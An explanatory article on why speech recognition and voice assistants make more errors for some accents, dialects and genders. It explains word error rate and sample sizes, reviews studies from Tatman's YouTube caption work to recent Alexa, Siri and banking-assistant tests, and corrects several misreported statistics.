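# Accent, dialect and gender gaps in speech recognition and voice assistants

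## How speech recognition works and how unequal accuracy is measured

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software converts speech into text. It makes more errors for speakers of some accents and dialects than for others, and in some tests it makes more errors for one gender. The size of these gaps, and which gender has the higher error rate, depend on the system and the test.

People use automatic speech recognition (ASR) in video captions, dictation, and voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant, which act on spoken requests. An accent is a group's shared way of pronouncing a language. It involves only pronunciation, so someone can speak standard English with a Scottish accent. A dialect is a regional or social variety that also has its own vocabulary and grammar. The standard variety is the prestige form that broadcasters and schools use, such as mainstream US English.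 Non-native speakers learned the language after their first one, and often pronounce it with some sounds from their first language.

Findings are more consistent for accent than for gender. Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, reviewed earlier studies and found that systems consistently do worse with non-native speakers and regional accents. Most of the gender studies in the review reported more errors for women, but some found no difference and others found more errors for men. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of system. Tatman and Kasten (2017), in *Effects of Talker Dialect, Gender & Race on Accuracy of Bing Speech*, compared two products on four American dialects and found statistically reliable differences in accuracy between dialects for YouTube's captions but not for Microsoft's Bing Speech. The choice of recordings also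 matters. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine recognisers. One of them, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had an error rate of 8.0% for both women and men on one collection of recordings, but 3.1% for women and 6.8% for men on another.

### From sound to text

A microphone picks up changes in air pressure, and the device stores them as a string of numbers, often 16,000 for each second of speech. Software then cuts that string into short overlapping slices. In OpenAI's recogniser Whisper, each slice lasts 25 milliseconds and a new one begins every 10 milliseconds (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). For each slice, the software calculates how much energy the sound has in each of 128 frequency bands. These figures, called acoustic features, keep much of what separates one vowel or consonant from another, and the rest of the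 system receives no other information about the sound.

The features then go into a neural network, which developers train on recordings paired with transcripts (680,000 hours for one version of Whisper). The first half of the network, the encoder, turns the features into a more compact description of the sound. The second half, the decoder, produces the text one piece at a time. At each step, it uses the audio and the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next piece. In the simplest version, it outputs the most probable one.

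A language model helps settle a doubtful sound by estimating how likely each word is to come next, given the text so far. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "the dog jumped over the", after which a language model might assign "fence" a 5% chance of coming next. Very few other words would be as likely, so a blurred "fence" has a good chance of being transcribed correctly.

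Isolated words are harder to recognise because there are no surrounding words to help identify them. Many speakers in the southern United States, for example, pronounce "pin" and "pen" with the same vowel. The recogniser can still identify "pen" in a sentence about signing a form, but in a list of single words it has no way to tell which of the two was meant.

Context can also lead a system to transcribe something the speaker didn't say. Ginjala and colleagues report that when an Indian-accented speaker said "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", a large version of Whisper produced the fluent but incorrect "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". Designs differ in how much they rely on context. One older type picks a letter for each slice of sound without regard to the letters around it, then merges the repeats, and has no language model unless engineers add one. The newest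 type feeds the audio into a large language model already trained on huge amounts of text.

None of this helps much with a pronunciation that is rare in the training recordings. Training adjusts the network to reduce its total error over those recordings, and a rare pronunciation barely affects that total. The network therefore learns which word a sound usually stands for among the best-represented speakers. When someone's vowel in one word resembles the majority's vowel in another, that usual word is the wrong one. Jurafsky and Martin give the general rule that speech is easier to recognise when the speaker uses a variety the system was trained on.

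Pronunciation alone can produce a gap. Koenecke and colleagues found higher error rates for Black than for white US speakers, and the gap remained when both groups said identical phrases, so vocabulary and grammar could not have caused it there. Dialect grammar can also be a handicap. The same paper reports the perplexity (roughly the number of reasonable continuations at each word) of certain phrases for the language model GPT-2. "He's a pastor" scored 67, while "He a pastor", which is regular grammar in African American Vernacular English, scored 305.

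### What a voice assistant adds

A voice assistant combines ASR with other programs. A small detector on the device listens for the wake word, such as "Alexa". When it detects the word, the device records the request and the ASR system transcribes it. Another program uses the transcript to identify the type of request and its details, such as "music" and "off". The assistant then carries out the action or speaks a reply.

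An error early in the chain can affect every later step. If the detector misses the wake word, the recogniser never receives the request. A transcription error may be harmless, as when "some" is dropped from "play some Queen", or it may reverse the request. In a 2018 Washington Post report carried by NDTV, a student raised in Colombia told Alexa to turn the music off and the volume went up. Such an outcome is not enough to identify which step failed.

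In newer assistants, a single model can take in audio and generate the answer without first producing a transcript. Testers then have no transcript to score, so they can only judge whether the answer fitted the request.

### Word error rate

Where there is a transcript, the usual score is the word error rate (WER). A program lines up the machine's transcript with a correct one and finds the smallest number of changes that would turn one into the other. Then

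WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of substituted words, D the number of deleted words, I the number of inserted words and N the number of words that the speaker actually said. Lower is better.

The newspaper's test supplies a real example. A speaker with a British accent read out a headline that began "Trump bulldozed Fox News host", and Alexa transcribed "trump bull diced a fox news heist". Lined up, the two look like this:

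| Spoken | Trump | bulldozed | – | – | Fox | News | host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribed | trump | bull | diced | a | fox | news | heist |
| Error | | substitution | insertion | insertion | | | substitution |

That makes two substitutions, no deletions and two insertions over five spoken words, so the WER is 4/5, or 80%. Alexa got five of the headline's other seven words right but turned "phone interviews" into "pain and beads", which adds three more errors. Over all twelve words, the WER is 7/12, or 58%. Scores vary widely on short snippets, which is one reason to be wary of figures based on a few phrases.

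WER can also exceed 100%, because N counts only the words spoken, while a recogniser can insert any number of extra words. If a speaker says only "bulldozed" and the recogniser outputs "bull diced a", it has made one substitution and two insertions for one spoken word, a WER of 300%. WER is therefore not the share of words that went wrong, although the two are close at low error rates.

The more serious weakness of WER is that it counts every error equally. The stray "a" in Alexa's transcript counts as much as "heist" for "host". Jurafsky and Martin write that researchers generally agree a score should give more weight to the words that carry the meaning, but have struggled to agree on one that suits every use. *The AI Act in a law enforcement context* (2024) cites a risk analysis of Chinese speech recognition for air traffic control in which a character error rate of just 3% was judged intolerable,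 because most of the errors were in numbers. The article also quotes Microsoft's rule of thumb for ordinary transcription, under which a WER of 5–10% is good, 20% is acceptable and 30% or more is poor. According to the article, correcting a machine transcript with a WER of about 30% takes as long as having a person transcribe the recording.

Very low published error rates can come from testing on speakers whose speech software already recognised relatively well. Good systems have an error rate of around 1.4% on the "clean" part of LibriSpeech, a widely used speech corpus (a collection of recordings with correct transcripts) made from audiobooks. LibriSpeech's creators ran a recogniser on every reader's recordings and put the half of readers with the lower error rates into "clean". According to Jurafsky and Martin, the accents in that half are also closer to US English.

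### One gap, several numbers

Suppose that a system has a WER of 20% for one group and 15% for another. Each line below describes that same result.

| Description | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute gap | 20 − 15 | 5 percentage points |
| Relative gap, measured from the lower rate | 5 / 15 | 33% more errors |
| Relative gap, measured from the higher rate | 5 / 20 | 25% fewer errors |
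| Loss of accuracy (100 minus WER) | (85 − 80) / 85 | about 6% less accurate |

All four are correct, but rewording one can make it false. Someone who changes "33% more errors" to "33% less accurate" reports a difference in accuracy of about 6% as 33%.

The choice of measure can change whether a system appears to be getting fairer. Patel and colleagues tested Dutch recognisers on text read aloud. The word error rate was 9.5% for adult native speakers and 52.2% for non-native teenagers. Adding artificially altered copies of the recordings to the training data lowered both rates by 2.6 percentage points. The absolute gap therefore stayed at 42.7 points, while the relative gap, as a percentage of the adults' rate, rose from 449% to 619%.

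Two recognisers can also rank in opposite orders depending on whether the gap is absolute or relative. On the second collection Ginjala and colleagues used, an older system called wav2vec2 had a WER of 27.5% for women and 37.9% for men, an absolute gap of 10.4 points and a relative gap of 38%. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had a relative gap of 118%, although its absolute gap was under 4 points and its error rate for men was far lower than wav2vec2's. Ginjala and colleagues recommend reporting each group's own error rate alongside any relative measure, which seems sensible.

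### What a fair comparison needs

A difference in error rates between two groups of recordings may come from the voices or from anything else that differs between the recordings. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a tester has to control.

The first thing to control when comparing groups is the text they read. If one group reads harder sentences than the other, its error rate will be higher regardless of accent. Giving everyone the same text removes this problem, but dialect speakers who read standard sentences aloud use none of their own vocabulary or grammar. The test then measures only accent and may understate the trouble they have with speech recognition in daily life.

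Recording conditions can affect error rates more than accent does. Jurafsky and Martin give typical error rates of 11% for phone calls between relatives and 25.5% for dinner parties recorded with distant microphones, compared with 1.4% for clean audiobooks. The same noise can also affect accents differently. When Ginjala and colleagues added moderate background noise, the error rate of Qwen3-ASR-1.7B rose from 7.8% to 11.3% on Indian-accented speech but fell from 4.6% to 3.9% on Canadian speech. Tests on quiet recordings may therefore miss a gap that appears with background noise.

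Testers also need to know more about the speakers than the one trait under study. Recognisers did much worse on men in Fair-Speech, a collection Meta built from recordings of 593 paid US participants giving the kind of commands people give to smart speakers. Ginjala and colleagues suggest that the gender gap shows up there because everyone read the same sentences, which exposes differences between voices. Herron and colleagues describe the recordings as spoken, not read, and offer a different explanation, that the men in Fair-Speech are far more likely than the women to be African American. When they compared only groups that matched on ethnicity, age, first language and social background, they found no statistically reliable gender difference in any of the three recognisers they tried. Their explanation is better supported because they tested it, though some of the matched groups were small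 and the results varied widely between groups.

Comparing age groups can also reveal hidden imbalance in a test. Voices change little in middle age, so if results differ clearly between two middle-aged groups, something other than age is probably the cause. Fair-Speech shows such a difference, with more errors for people aged 31 to 45 than for any other age group.

A comparison needs enough speakers, because recordings of the same person resemble each other. A thousand clips from five speakers are much closer to five observations than to a thousand. It is safer to calculate each speaker's word error rate (WER) and then average across speakers. Suppose one speaker says 900 words with a WER of 10% and another says 100 words with a WER of 50%. Pooling their words gives a WER of 14%, while averaging their individual rates gives 30%.

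How many speakers are enough depends on the size of the gap (δ) and on how much individuals within a group differ from one another (the standard deviation, σ):

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

The two constants set the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. Herron and colleagues assume a gap of 10 points and a standard deviation of 15, which gives about 35 speakers in each group. More recordings per person make each individual's score more precise but don't reduce the differences between individuals, so they cannot replace more speakers. Halving the gap quadruples the number of speakers needed, so a study would need about 140 in each group to detect the 5-point difference between 20% and 15%.

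## The YouTube caption studies and the dispute over gender

A widely repeated claim that speech recognition works far better for men goes back to a 2016 blog post by the linguist Rachael Tatman, then at the University of Washington. She compared YouTube's automatic captions with what people said in the videos. Tatman checked more than 1,500 words by hand across 50 videos, according to Larson's *Research shows gender bias in Google’s voice recognition*. Eticas Foundation's *Gender bias in Google’s speech recognition* reports that YouTube correctly captioned 47% of the average woman's words and 60% of the average man's.

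### How "almost 70%" became "70% more likely"

Tatman also gave the gap as a Cohen's d of 0.7. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within a group. A gap of 13 points and a d of 0.7 imply a standard deviation of about 19 points, so accuracy varied widely among speakers of the same gender.

A d can be turned into a statement about pairs of people. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the chance that a randomly chosen man gets better captions than a randomly chosen woman is

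P = Φ(d / √2) = Φ(0.495) ≈ 0.69

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve lying below the given value. With no gap at all the chance would be 50%. Tatman wrote that there was an "almost 70% chance" of the man's captions being the more accurate, which is right. In the remaining 31% of pairs, the woman's captions would be better.

Tatman's 70% was the chance that the software would caption a given man more accurately than a given woman. Caroline Criado Perez's book *Invisible Women* misreports it, describing Google's software as "70% more likely to accurately recognise male speech than female speech" in a passage reproduced in *You've gone ultrasonic again* (2019). A summary on The Fix Podcast's *Invisible Women* page shortens that to "70% more likely to understand men". The software captioned 60% of men's words correctly and 47% of women's, so it was about 28% more likely to get a word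 right when a man said it. To be 70% more likely, it would have had to caption 80% of men's words correctly.

Other writers understate the gap. In *The Equality Machine*, Lobel calls Google's speech recognition "13 percent more accurate for men", but the difference is 13 percentage points.

Google disputed the original finding. A company representative told Larson that the sample was relatively small, with no information on how Tatman had drawn it or how many speakers it contained. The representative also said that Google's 2015 paper, about a recogniser built for children, had found a WER 10% lower for females. The complaint about size was barely fair. By the sample-size formula given earlier, reliably detecting a d of 0.7 takes about 32 speakers in each group, or 64 in total, and the sample had 50 videos. Google's figure doesn't refute Tatman's because it came from a different test.

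### Eighty people reading a word list

A year later, Tatman (2017) published a fuller study, *Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube's Automatic Captions*, and put the data and code online. It covered 80 native speakers of English, eight men and eight women from each of five regions. Tatman found the videos by searching YouTube for the region's name and "accent tag", a genre in which people say where they come from, read a set list of words and answer questions such as what they call gym shoes. Tatman scored only the word list.

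This is a very hard test for a recogniser. The words, such as "pecan", "caramel" and "aunt", come without context and were chosen because people pronounce them in different ways. "Lawyer" usually starts like "loy" in California and like "law" in Georgia. The error rates are therefore much higher than they would be for ordinary speech, and the gaps between dialects may be wider too.

Tatman analysed the results with a mixed-effects regression, a method that estimates the effects of gender and dialect together while allowing for other sources of variation. One such source was the year. YouTube generates captions soon after an upload, the uploads spanned five years, and the software improved over that time. The paper plots individual speakers, and Jimenez and Kern (2026), in *Dialect and Gender Bias in YouTube's Spanish Captioning System*, list the group averages:

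| Region | WER, women | WER, men | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 38% | 30% | 8 |
| New England | 49% | 37% | 12 |
| Georgia | 56% | 37% | 19 |
| New Zealand | 60% | 27% | 33 |
| Scotland | 52% | 55% | −3 |
| All five | 51% | 37% | 14 |

Women had reliably more errors overall, and Tatman found no region where the captions were reliably better for them. The three American regions alone average a 13-point gap, so the result doesn't depend on New Zealand's extreme figures. The gaps for individual regions are much less certain. With eight men and eight women per region, and the spread between speakers that Tatman's test implies (about 18 points), the study could reliably detect only gaps of about 25 points or more, and only New Zealand's is that large.

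Scotland was the only region with reliably worse captions than the others. Tatman considered whether Google had neglected a small market, but rejected the idea because New Zealand has about four-fifths of Scotland's population and similar income per head.

The study had no independent measure of recording quality. Tatman tried to allow for it by including each speaker as a factor in the regression, but with only one recording per person, the regression could not separate the effect of a speaker's voice from that of their microphone. If the men in these videos tended to own better equipment, that would explain some of the gender gap. Tatman also had little information on the speakers' age, education or ethnicity.

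### Pitch and training data as explanations

Women's voices are higher-pitched on average, and earlier researchers had found high-pitched speech harder to recognise. Tatman ran a small test of the effect of pitch. One woman with a standard American accent read the word list into a headset microphone in a quiet room. Tatman then shifted the recording's pitch up and down in 20-hertz steps, up to 60 hertz each way, uploaded all seven versions, and found that pitch made no significant difference.

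YouTube got only 9 of the 434 words wrong, about one per version, which left little room for a difference. (That is a WER of 2%; the paper prints it as .002, which would be 0.2%.) Californian women in the main study averaged 38% on much the same words. Tatman suggests that the captioning software had improved or that the slow, careful reading helped. Either way, something other than gender or dialect lowered the error rate by more than any gap in the table.

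Tatman's preferred explanation was unbalanced training data. Men account for about 69% of the speech in TIMIT, a widely distributed speech corpus. Switchboard, a corpus of telephone calls, has too few women, Southerners and people without a college education. Several other popular corpora don't record the speakers' gender or dialect. Google's training data is secret, so Tatman could not check whether it had the same faults.

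This mechanism has experimental support for dialect. Tatman (2017), in *Modeling the Perceptual Learning of Novel Dialect Features*, trained a simple vowel classifier on data that was 90% from one dialect. When New Zealand recordings were labeled American, the classifier made some of the same mistakes as American listeners given the same false label, such as taking a New Zealander's "had" for "head".

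The evidence for gender is weaker. *Modeling Gender and Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Harris, Mgbahurike and colleagues, 2024) summarises two experiments that varied the gender balance of the training data. In one, French-language models trained on a single gender produced no significant disparity compared with models trained on balanced data. In the other, gender balance made little difference, but adding speakers and topics improved accuracy. One reason may be that women and men from the same place share most of their pronunciation, so a recogniser trained mainly on men still learns most of what it needs for women, but not for a dialect that is missing from the recordings.

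### No reliable gender gap in the second study

In the second 2017 study, Tatman and Kasten compared YouTube's captions with Bing Speech and found no reliable difference in WER between women and men for either system. Tatman lists the four American dialects tested as those of Alabama, California and Michigan, plus General American, the accent that most Americans hear as belonging to no region. The error rate of YouTube's captions differed reliably by both dialect and race, and was lowest on average for General American speakers and for white speakers.

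This result conflicts with the first study, which found a clear gender gap among its American speakers on YouTube. It weakens the case for a general bias against women in YouTube's captions, though a modest sample can miss a real gap. The evidence on dialect is more consistent, since both studies found differences on YouTube.

### YouTube's captions in Spanish

YouTube offers a single automatic captioning option for Spanish, which is an official language in 21 countries. Jimenez and Kern tested it on recordings of 278 speakers from seven Latin American countries. They joined the recordings into black-screen videos of about half an hour, uploaded them and scored the captions for 2,147 sentences.

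| Country | Women (speakers) | WER, women | Men (speakers) | WER, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico | 5 | 16% | 0 | – |
| Mexico | 36 | 19% | 69 | 20% |
| Peru | 18 | 20% | 20 | 20% |
| Chile | 13 | 21% | 18 | 22% |
| Colombia | 16 | 22% | 17 | 22% |
| Venezuela | 11 | 23% | 12 | 21% |
| Argentina | 30 | 24% | 13 | 23% |
| All | 129 | 20% | 149 | 21% |

The gender gap is one percentage point overall and at most two within any country. Word error rate ranges from 16% in Puerto Rico to 24% in Argentina, but the Puerto Rico figure is based on five women.

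The Mexican figures are also hard to compare with the rest. They come from TEDx talks, where people spoke freely to an audience, while the other six countries' recordings come from a project in which volunteers mostly read prepared sentences aloud. The headline scores count a wrong capital letter as an error, and the Mexican reference transcripts were all lowercase. Jimenez and Kern give Mexico an overall WER of 18%, which is lower than their figure for either gender.

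Jimenez and Kern fitted twelve regressions with different combinations of country, gender, pitch and loudness to find out what drove the errors. They ranked the regressions by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is lower for a closer fit and higher for each extra variable, so lower scores are better. The regression with gender alone scored −1,510 and the one with country alone scored −1,537. Adding loudness to either lowered the score to about −1,780, and with loudness included, no country differed significantly from Mexico.

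Jimenez and Kern conclude that the captioning system performs worse on some dialects than others, but their own regressions only weakly support this. A recording's loudness depends on the microphone and the speaker's distance from it as well as on the voice, so part of the apparent difference between countries may come from how people made the recordings.

They also suggest that YouTube's captions vary less in accuracy across Spanish dialects than across English ones, comparing their 8-point range with a 25-point difference between Scotland and California in Tatman's data. The 25-point figure is for men only, and the difference is about 20 points when both genders are included. More importantly, Tatman scored isolated words picked to expose dialect differences, in captions that YouTube had generated years earlier, so the comparison can't show whether the language or the test explains the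 smaller Spanish range.

### Gender gaps in other recognisers

The widest comparison outside YouTube, *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2024), tested OpenAI's Whisper and Meta's SeamlessM4T in 19 languages. Newer models have since overtaken both. The tests used two collections of read sentences, Common Voice and Fleurs, and one of European Parliament speeches, VoxPopuli, which covered 11 of the languages. The paper reports each gap as WER for women minus WER for men, as a percentage of the men's WER, so a positive number means more errors for women. On this scale, the gap is +38% for the YouTube word lists and −5% for the Spanish captions.

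Both models did better with women on average in Fleurs and VoxPopuli. In Common Voice the gaps were wide, favoring women in some languages and men in others. The gaps were smaller in VoxPopuli's parliamentary speeches, and the two models agreed closely on them for most languages. Attanasio and colleagues call the differences statistically significant, but they ran the test on averages from 1,000 random resamples of the same recordings. With enough resamples, even a trivial difference would pass this test, so the size and direction of the gaps are better evidence.

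The researchers then looked for a cause in the speakers' voices. Women and men usually differed in pitch, loudness and speaking rate, but these differences rarely correlated with the gap in errors. The one strong exception was SeamlessM4T on VoxPopuli, where the correlation between pitch and the gap was −0.83. Across individual sentences, the three features together explained about 3% of the variation in error rates on average. This fits Tatman's small pitch experiment and is much stronger evidence because it covers many voices.

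Common Voice also lets contributors describe their gender as "other". SeamlessM4T made 53% more errors for this group than for men in Catalan and 39% more in English, but about the same number in French. The samples ranged from 8 to 86 recordings, and Attanasio and colleagues rightly treat the result as exploratory.

More training data has not eliminated gender gaps. *Towards measuring fairness in Speech Recognition* (2021) reports tests of several models, including one trained on over 2 million hours of social media video, on 846 hours of recordings. Every model's results sometimes differed significantly between genders.

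What people are doing when they speak may matter more. Attanasio and colleagues cite earlier studies of Dutch and English conversation in which recognisers did better with women. The researchers in those studies pointed to men's more informal speech and more frequent hesitations. Harris and colleagues found a similar result in 13 hours of podcasts they collected in four varieties used in the United States: Standard American English, African American Vernacular English, Chicano English (a Mexican American dialect) and Spanglish, which mixes English and Spanish. The most accurate recogniser they tried, a medium-sized Whisper, had a WER of 21.5% on podcasts with only women and 32.8% on those with only men.

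Among speakers of Standard American English, though, men had the advantage. Those speakers make up more than half the sample, so the women's overall advantage must come from the other three varieties or from a different mix of varieties among the men. Each of those three has only nine or ten speakers, or about five of each gender. Topic and recording quality also varied between podcasts.

Sikasote, Suleman and Buys (2026), in *AfriBED*, removed one of these problems by having women and men read the same sentences. Their speakers were students in Zambia, 80 reading in Bemba and 127 in Nyanja. All four recognisers they tested did better with men in Bemba and with women in Nyanja. The score here is the character error rate, which counts wrong letters instead of wrong words. For one of the recognisers, called SSA-HuBERT-XL, the results were:

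| Speakers | Bemba, women | Bemba, men | Nyanja, women | Nyanja, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17.2% | 16.7% | 29.4% | 37.5% |
| Native only | 15.7% | 15.5% | 24.7% | 24.9% |
| Non-native only | 19.9% | 18.3% | 39.7% | 54.6% |

Among native speakers, the gender gap nearly disappears in both languages. The 8-point gap in Nyanja comes almost entirely from the non-native speakers, of whom 39 were men and 11 were women. Non-native speakers also made up a larger share of the men than of the women, which raised the men's average further. Sikasote and colleagues suspect that background noise raised the Nyanja error rates overall, and it may have affected some groups of recordings more than others.

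So a gender gap in the averages can reflect a gap between native and non-native speakers, much as the gender gap in Fair-Speech disappeared once researchers compared matched groups. Few of the studies above matched their groups, which may be why their results disagree. Tatman's 2017 result is reasonable evidence that YouTube's older captions made more mistakes on women's word lists, but it doesn't show that speech recognition in general works better for men. Some systems make more errors for women on some material, but later studies have found at least as many cases of the reverse, and no one has found a property of women's voices that would make them harder to recognise in general.

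## Smart-speaker tests and what misrecognition costs users

Tests of smart speakers often count how many requests the device handles correctly, rather than scoring each word as Tatman did with YouTube's captions. The best-known figures come from the Washington Post's July 2018 investigation of the "accent gap" in Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant. More than 100 people in nearly 20 cities took part, according to NDTV's copy of the article. The newspaper reported separate tests by two companies, which some later coverage conflated.

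### Seventy commands

Globalme, a Vancouver firm that adapts products for local languages, asked people in the US and Canada to say 70 set commands, such as "Start playing Queen" and "How close am I to the nearest Walmart?" It filmed them, grouped them by where they had grown up or spent most of their lives, and judged whether each of the smart speaker's responses was accurate.

The differences between American regions were small. People with Southern accents were 3% less likely than people with Western accents to get an accurate response from a Google Home, and Alexa did 2% worse with Midwestern accents than with East Coast ones. Native Spanish speakers got accurate responses 6% less often than people from around California or Washington state. Accuracy was about 80% for Chinese, Indian and Spanish accents together.

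Two technology sites published further Globalme figures that don't obviously agree with these. PhoneArena's *Google Assistant and Alexa have trouble understanding certain accents* gives overall accuracy as 83% for Google and 86% for Alexa. Engadget's *Voice assistants still have problems understanding strong accents* reports a drop of up to 4.2% for Spanish accents, rather than 6%.

The percentages most likely differ because they are measured from different baselines. PhoneArena lists US accents at +1% to +3.1% on Alexa and +0.1% to +3% on Google, which look like differences from each device's overall accuracy. The spread within each range then matches the regional gaps of 2% and 3%. The 4.2% drop would also be measured from the overall average, while the 6% compares Spanish speakers with Westerners, who scored above that average.

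On requests to play music and other media, the Google Home's accuracy was 91.8% for people from the eastern US and 79.9% for native Spanish speakers, a gap of 12 percentage points, or about twice the overall gap. Easterners scored highest on these requests, although the Post reported that Google's device did best with Western and Midwestern accents. Titles and artists' names may be harder to recognise than the rest of a command, but no one published the number of speakers or commands behind each figure.

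That missing number matters most for the regional gaps. If accuracy varied between speakers of the same accent with a standard deviation of 10 points, reliably detecting a 3-point gap would take about 170 people in each group, by the sample-size formula given earlier. The investigation seems to have had far fewer, so the regional differences could easily be due to chance. The deficit for non-native speakers is more believable because it is larger and fits other research.

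### Three headlines and a misreported 30%

Pulse Labs' *Do you have an accent, or do other people?* describes the second test, which the voice-testing startup designed for the Post. People read three Post headlines aloud to Alexa, and Pulse Labs compared each headline with Alexa's transcript. One recording produced the "bull diced" transcript used earlier to illustrate word error rate (WER).

The score was the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. It is similar to WER, but it counts characters instead of words and isn't divided by length. In one recording, Alexa transcribed "As" as "ask" and "falls" as "fall". It added one character and dropped another, so the distance is 2. The WER is 20%, because two of the headline's ten words are wrong.

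The data scientist Julia Silge analysed the results for Pulse Labs and published the working. Silge (2018), in *Amazon Alexa and Accented English*, gives these figures:

| Accent | Recordings | Mean distance | p-value against standard US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard US ("flat") | 46 | 8.7 | – |
| Other native (Southern US, British, Australian) | 33 | 9.6 | 0.58 |
| Non-native | 20 | 12.0 | 0.18 |

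A p-value of 0.18 means that if Alexa handled both groups equally well, samples like these would still show a gap at least this large about 18% of the time, which is above the usual 5% cutoff. The data are compatible with anything from 8.1 more wrong characters for non-native speakers to 1.6 fewer. Silge calculated that confirming a gap of 3 characters would take about 93 recordings in each group. Even that may be too few, because if everyone read all three headlines, the 20 non-native recordings came from only about seven people.

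Silge also found that the median distance was over 30% greater for non-native speakers. The Post reported this as "about 30 percent more inaccuracies", which fairly describes the sample, but didn't mention that the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Other outlets then turned it into a different claim. VentureBeat wrote that both companies' speakers were "30 percent less likely to understand" non-American accents. The Next Web's *Alexa needs better training to understand non-American accents* (2018) made the same claim about Alexa alone and attributed it to the thousands of voice commands, but those commands came from the other test.

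This is the mix-up between errors and accuracy described earlier. The three headlines average about 74 characters, so distances of 8.7 and 12.0 leave roughly 88% and 84% of the text correct, a fall of about 5%. Globalme's results also rule out the stronger claim. If the devices responded accurately to about 86% of native speakers' commands, a 30% lower chance would mean about 60% for non-native speakers, but Globalme found 80%. The headline test didn't include Google's device. The finding also doesn't cover "non-American" accents in general, since the native group included British and Australian speakers and did about as well as standard US speakers.

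Amazon and Google officials didn't dispute the results, but called them informal and limited. They said accents remained one of their main challenges. Amazon said that "as more people speak to Alexa, and with various accents, Alexa's understanding will improve". Google said it would keep improving recognition as it expanded its datasets. Neither company's statement included accuracy figures by accent. The improvement Amazon described depends on people with poorly recognised accents using the product, and some don't. A marine biologist from Barcelona, who had spoken English for 13 years, told the Post that bad experiences had put him off buying a smart speaker.

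### Later tests of Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant

Later in 2018, VentureBeat reported a test by Vocalize.ai, a lab that evaluates speech recognition. The lab played 36 isolated two-syllable words to three smart speakers in US, Indian and Chinese accents. The Google Home recognised every word in all three accents. Amazon's Echo and Apple's HomePod each recognised about 94% of the words (34) in the US and Indian accents but 78% (28) in the Chinese one. Background noise widened the differences between devices. The Echo needed Chinese-accented speech to be 19 decibels louder than the noise, while the Google Home rarely needed more than 5 decibels for any accent. The lab used only one speaker per accent, so the differences between accents may reflect the individual speakers.

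Medication names were a harder and better-documented test. Palanica, Thommandram and colleagues (2019), in *Do you understand the words that are comin outta my mouth?*, recorded 46 employees of a Toronto health company asking about the 50 most dispensed drugs in the United States, by brand and generic name, and played the recordings to Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant. Twelve speakers had accents from outside Canada, including four from England and Scotland. Palanica and Fossat (2021), in *Medication Name Comprehension of Intelligent Virtual Assistants*, played the same recordings to updated versions of the assistants. The percentages below are the share of names each assistant recognised.

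| Assistant | Canadian accent, 2019 | Other accents, 2019 | Everyone, 2019 | Everyone, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Assistant | 89.0% | 85.3% | 88.0% | 85.6% |
| Siri | 57.0% | 48.8% | 54.9% | 76.7% |
| Alexa | 53.0% | 41.7% | 50.1% | 65.4% |

In 2019 the accent gap was statistically significant for Alexa and Siri but not for Google. Gender made no significant difference. Mispronunciation probably doesn't explain the gap, because the researchers scored the two accent groups about equally on how well they pronounced the drug names. Alexa tended to split a name wherever the speaker paused, so "atorvastatin" became "a tour of staten".

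Before the drug names, every participant asked three easy questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and all three assistants recognised every one. A test of only such questions would have shown no accent gap.

By 2021 the accent difference was no longer significant for any assistant. Palanica and Fossat credit better software, and Alexa and Siri had improved for both accent groups, but the researchers had also switched to newer devices. Twelve accented speakers are too few to show that a gap has closed. Reliably detecting Google's 3.7-point difference from 2019, for instance, would have required about 55 speakers in each group.

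Published accent tests of the current versions of Alexa, Siri and Gemini are hard to find. The closest recent evidence comes from tests of voice models that companies sell to developers. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these models on customer-service tasks such as exchanging an order. A language model decided what the simulated callers said, and speech software voiced it. With American accents and clean audio, OpenAI's model completed 71% of the retail tasks, xAI's 48% and Google's 45%. With more varied accents, the figures fell to 60% for OpenAI and 30% for xAI, but only to 44% for Google.

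With 114 retail tasks, xAI's drop is too large to attribute to chance, but OpenAI's might be partly chance. The result shows that sensitivity to accent still varies widely between companies. It is weaker evidence of how real speakers fare, because synthetic voices may not reproduce their accents accurately.

### How a wrong word becomes a wrong answer

The bank NatWest tested how transcription errors affect an assistant's answers. In *Mind the Accent Gap*, Haq, Rudovic and colleagues (2026) recorded 90 people from four accent groups (Scottish, southern English, other British and non-British) reading banking questions. Eleven versions of speech recognition software transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a database query. A query counted as correct only if all five of its parts, such as the time period, were right.

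On clean recordings, the average WER was 6.0%, but 21.9% of the queries were wrong. Haq and colleagues give no score for perfect transcripts, so the language model itself may have caused some of these errors. But systems with lower WERs generally produced more correct queries (the correlation was −0.93).

The effect on the customer depended on the kind of error. When one speaker asked about the previous year's spending at Tesco, a supermarket chain, the software produced "Hi Monte Santesco last year". The assistant didn't attempt an answer, so a customer would at least know to try again. Mishearing "60" as "sixteen" or "six" is worse, because the assistant then reports spending over the wrong number of days as if it had heard correctly.

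The "other British" group, which combined Northern Irish, Welsh, Yorkshire, Manchester and Midlands accents, had the fewest correct queries under most recording conditions. Contrary to the usual pattern, non-British speakers did not have the highest word error rate on any system.

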